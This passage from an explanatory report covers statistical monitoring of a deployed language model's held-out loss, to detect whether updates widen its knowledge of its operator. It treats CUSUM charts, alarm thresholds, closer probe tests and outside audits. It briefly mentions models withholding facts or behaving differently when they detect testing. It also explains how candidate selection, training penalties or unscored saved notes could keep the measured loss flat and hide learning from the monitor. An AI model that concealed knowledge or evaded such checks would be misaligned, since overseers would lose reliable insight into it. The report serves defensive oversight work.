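1. **Record a baseline before release.** Score the model on every corpus and keep a frozen copy. Score that copy several times on the live hardware, because a busy server can return slightly different probabilities for the same request. Then train a few spare copies on data with nothing new in it, to see how much the loss varies when there is nothing to learn.
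2. **Fix the alarm rule and the response.** Write down the threshold, the tests that follow an alarm and who can stop an update.
3. **Score each update before users get it.** If updates come too often for this, score at fixed intervals and save every version.
4. **Subtract the changes that have other causes.** Compare the result with the scores of the frozen copy and the matched control corpus.
5. **Send any significant fall to closer tests.** Keep the previous version in service until they are finished.
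6. **Run the closer tests now and then without an alarm.** Otherwise the operator will never find out what the loss is missing.

Operators often neglect the second step. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops on monitoring held by NIST, the US standards agency. Participants said they lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, and one said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses, including human review, an audit, switching to a fallback system and suspending a single feature.

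Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it was large both in absolute terms and compared with the service's usual variation. Requiring a minimum size is riskier for held-out loss, because a fall of 0.001 nats across a whole corpus can come from hundreds of much better predictions. A minimum makes more sense for scores on fact-bearing tokens alone.

### Checking fifty corpora every month

Suppose an operator has 50 corpora, checks them monthly and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check. Even if the model learns nothing, the expected number of false alarms is

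50 × 12 × 0.01 = 6 a year.

If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any month is about 40%. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster, because one odd update can affect many corpora at once.

Applying the Bonferroni correction to a year's 600 checks would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it would raise the threshold for a fall in loss from 2.3 standard errors to 3.8. The chance of detecting a real fall of three standard errors would then drop from 75% to 22%.

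It may be better to keep the 1% threshold and confirm each alarm on a second batch of documents. If the errors in the two batches are independent, chance alone triggers both alarms once in 10,000 checks, or 0.06 times a year at 600 checks a year. A real fall of three standard errors triggers both 56% of the time. The operator can collect the second batch after the first alarm, which also makes a leak less likely. But a second batch only guards against an unlucky choice of documents, not against an update that has randomly shifted the model's predictions.

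### Adding up small falls

Checking each month separately wastes information, since five slightly low scores in a row are more suspicious than one. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and manufacturers use it to detect small shifts in a production process. To detect a fall, the operator calculates

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k), where yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ₀) / σ₀.

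Here xᵢ is the change in loss since release, minus the change on the control corpus. μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of xᵢ when the model has learned nothing relevant. The allowance k is usually half the shift, in standard deviations, that the operator wants to detect quickly. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h.

The invented example below uses μ₀ = 0, σ₀ = 0.008 nats, k = 0.5 and h = 5. In the fourth month, the model learns something about the operator.

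| Month | Adjusted change in loss (nats) | In standard deviations | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.004 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.008 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +0.002 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.016 | −2.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | −0.012 | −1.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | −0.014 | −1.75 | 3.75 |
| 7 | −0.010 | −1.25 | 4.50 |
| 8 | −0.016 | −2.00 | 6.00 |

No single month passes the 1% threshold of 2.3 standard deviations, but the sum passes 5 in month 8. The sum was last zero in month 3, which suggests that the change began around month 4. The operator should therefore first look at what went into the fourth update.

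The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the CUSUM with a plain chart that sounds an alarm when a single score is more than three standard deviations from the mean. After a shift of one standard deviation, the plain chart takes 44 checks on average to sound an alarm, while the CUSUM takes about 10. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 checks against one every 370. Those figures are for charts that watch for both rises and falls. A CUSUM that watches only for falls gives a false alarm about once in 930 checks, so 50 of them checked monthly would give roughly two false alarms every three years. The plain chart is slightly faster when the shift is very large, and people often run the two together, according to the chapter.

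After dealing with an alarm, an operator can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the correction didn't work. This reduces the average number of checks needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more common.

These figures assume that the errors in successive scores are independent, which is doubtful here. If the operator scores the same memos every month, their peculiarities recur in each score, and the chart adds them up as if they were new evidence. Using fresh memos each month avoids this, but the random effects of one update also stay in the weights and carry over to the next. The operator should therefore try the chart on a series of harmless updates and raise h if it gives too many false alarms.

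A CUSUM will also give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Methods based on e-values can limit the chance of ever giving one. An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet that something has changed. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so an operator who sounds the alarm at 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, however often they check the results. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies this approach to deployed credit-risk models.

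### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Suppose that one update in 20 widens the model's knowledge, and that the test catches 60% of these and gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest. All three figures are invented. Out of 1,000 updates, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge widened | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Knowledge did not widen | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 77.5 | 922.5 | 1,000 |

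An alarm is right 30 times out of 77.5, or 39% of the time. That is too low to prove that knowledge has widened but much higher than the 5% the operator started with, and the operator has to run the closer tests on only 8% of updates. When there is no alarm, the chance that knowledge has widened is 20 out of 922.5, or 2.2%.

A 2.2% chance is small for one update but accumulates over many. If a year's twelve updates all fail to trigger further testing, and the updates are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them widened the model's knowledge.

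The test will also work better on some kinds of update than others. Chauvin and colleagues' check could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it and the methods they compared it with were all poor at detecting updates made with LoRA, a common type of adapter. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

The calculation is least reliable when a system learns in ways that do not affect the loss, such as through saved notes that the operator leaves out of the scoring. An alarm then occurs only by chance, 5% of the time.

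| Share of widening that the test cannot see | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of widening after a silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.2% |
| Half | 25% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.7% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the operator learns nothing from the test. An operator can estimate the 60% by teaching known facts to copies of its model, but it can't estimate the hidden share this way because it would first have to think of every route.

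### Four closer tests

Fill-in-the-blank probes are a good first test. The operator writes a short sentence such as "The person who approves updates is ___" and, in both the updated model and the frozen copy, compares the probability of the right name with those of 20 wrong but plausible ones. This links the fall in loss to a particular fact and removes any help from the surrounding text. But a model that can complete the sentence may still be unable to use the fact.

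Direct questions test that, especially if the model can reason before it answers. They are also the only one of the four tests that resembles ordinary use. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the fact, may fail to recall it or, in principle, may be withholding it. Rao and colleagues note that some models can tell when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

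Fine-tuning the model briefly on half of the questions, as described earlier, helps the operator interpret wrong answers by showing whether the model could answer correctly after a little more training.

All three tests require a list of facts to ask about. Inspecting the model's training data can turn up facts that nobody had thought to list. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. But a model will have forgotten, or never learned, much of what is in its training data. Inspecting the data also won't show that a model has become better at recalling what it already knew.

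The table gives rough computing times for a 70-billion-parameter model, using the same assumptions as the earlier cost calculation. The test sizes are invented.

| Test | Time on one GPU | Main work for people | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on 300,000 tokens | 2 minutes | Collecting documents | Anything the documents mention |
| 500 blanks, 20 names each | 1 minute | Writing sentences and wrong names | Listed facts, as predictions |
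| 200 questions, four reasoned answers each | 2 to 3 hours | Writing questions and grading | Listed facts, as usable knowledge |
| Fine-tuning on 500 questions | 5 minutes, plus retesting | Writing questions and setting up training | Listed facts that are stored but hard to recall |
| A language model reading 100 million tokens of update data | 10 hours | Checking what it flags | Anything the model met in training |

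For a single alarm, the main expense is the time people spend on the questions, which have to be rewritten when the staff or procedures change. Even ten GPU-hours cost only about $30. Computing costs are more of a problem when tests run regularly. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A person reading 100 million tokens at 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours, so the table lists a language model for this task.

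Loss is also easier to compare across updates than the output of probes that read the model's internal state. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fine-tuning badly degraded about half of the combinations of monitor and layer tested and made roughly one in seven unusable. The information was often still there, but the update had changed how the model represented it, so the old probe no longer read it correctly. An operator would have to refit such probes after each update. Loss needs no refitting, because a probability of 10% means the same thing before and after an update.

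It may be better to use the more informative tests from the start than to wait for an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (2025) describes a version of CUSUM that switches between two tests and limits how often it uses the more informative one. It starts with the more informative test in case a change comes early. An operator could likewise ask the direct questions after each of the first few updates, then rely more on loss if the results are reassuring.

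### When the number becomes a target

Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law as a problem for monitoring in general. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer can very easily make its loss look worse, so an update team that wanted to avoid an alarm could probably keep the measured loss flat.

This can happen even if the team doesn't cheat. Suppose it trains ten candidate updates and releases the one with the smallest fall in loss. If random variation between candidates has a standard deviation of 0.008 nats, the released update's measured fall will be about 0.012 nats too small on average, enough to hide a real fall of that size from the report.

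Training can also keep the held-out loss from changing. Marek and colleagues used a penalty to prevent forgetting. If a team applied a similar penalty to text resembling the operator's memos, the loss on memos might barely change while the model learned the same facts from conversations and gave them in answer to questions. A team might add such a penalty to keep the model stable and unintentionally make the test less sensitive.

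The best defence is probably a second set of documents, in different formats, that the update team never sees and that is held by people who don't answer to that team. They should score the model on it only occasionally and report just whether the result agrees with the main corpus. If the loss falls on the hidden set but not on the main one, something in the training is keeping the main loss from falling. The operator should also record the score of every candidate model, including those it rejects, and list any penalty used in training.

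### Outside checks and current practice

An outsider can do little of this through a commercial interface. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned any token probabilities. Those services gave probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position in the model's own reply, which is not enough to calculate held-out loss. A provider could also recognise the test requests and treat them differently.

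To do a proper check, an outsider would need the deployed version with its adapters and memory, the frozen copy and, ideally, the data from each update. This material is sensitive because the weights are valuable to thieves, users' conversations may contain personal data that the operator cannot legally share, and the operator-related corpus reveals how the operator oversees the model. It therefore seems more practical for the outsider to work inside the organisation, choosing the texts and watching the scoring without taking anything away. The operator could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the frozen copy and the test documents at release, so that the outsider can confirm later that nobody has replaced them.

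Some AI companies are proposing this kind of access for other reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to provide for independent assessors inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also supports resident outside auditors. These assessors and auditors would check safety practices generally, but with that access they could also run a loss check in an afternoon.

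No developer or regulator appears to have said publicly that it monitors a deployed model's held-out loss to see whether its knowledge is widening. The scores OpenAI publishes are for successive base models. Rao and colleagues include a system's capabilities under functionality monitoring, but the problems they list there are mostly about detecting when a system gets worse. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a risk assessment before a significant update to an existing model. The chapter covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so a narrow model that slowly learned about its operator would probably fall outside it.
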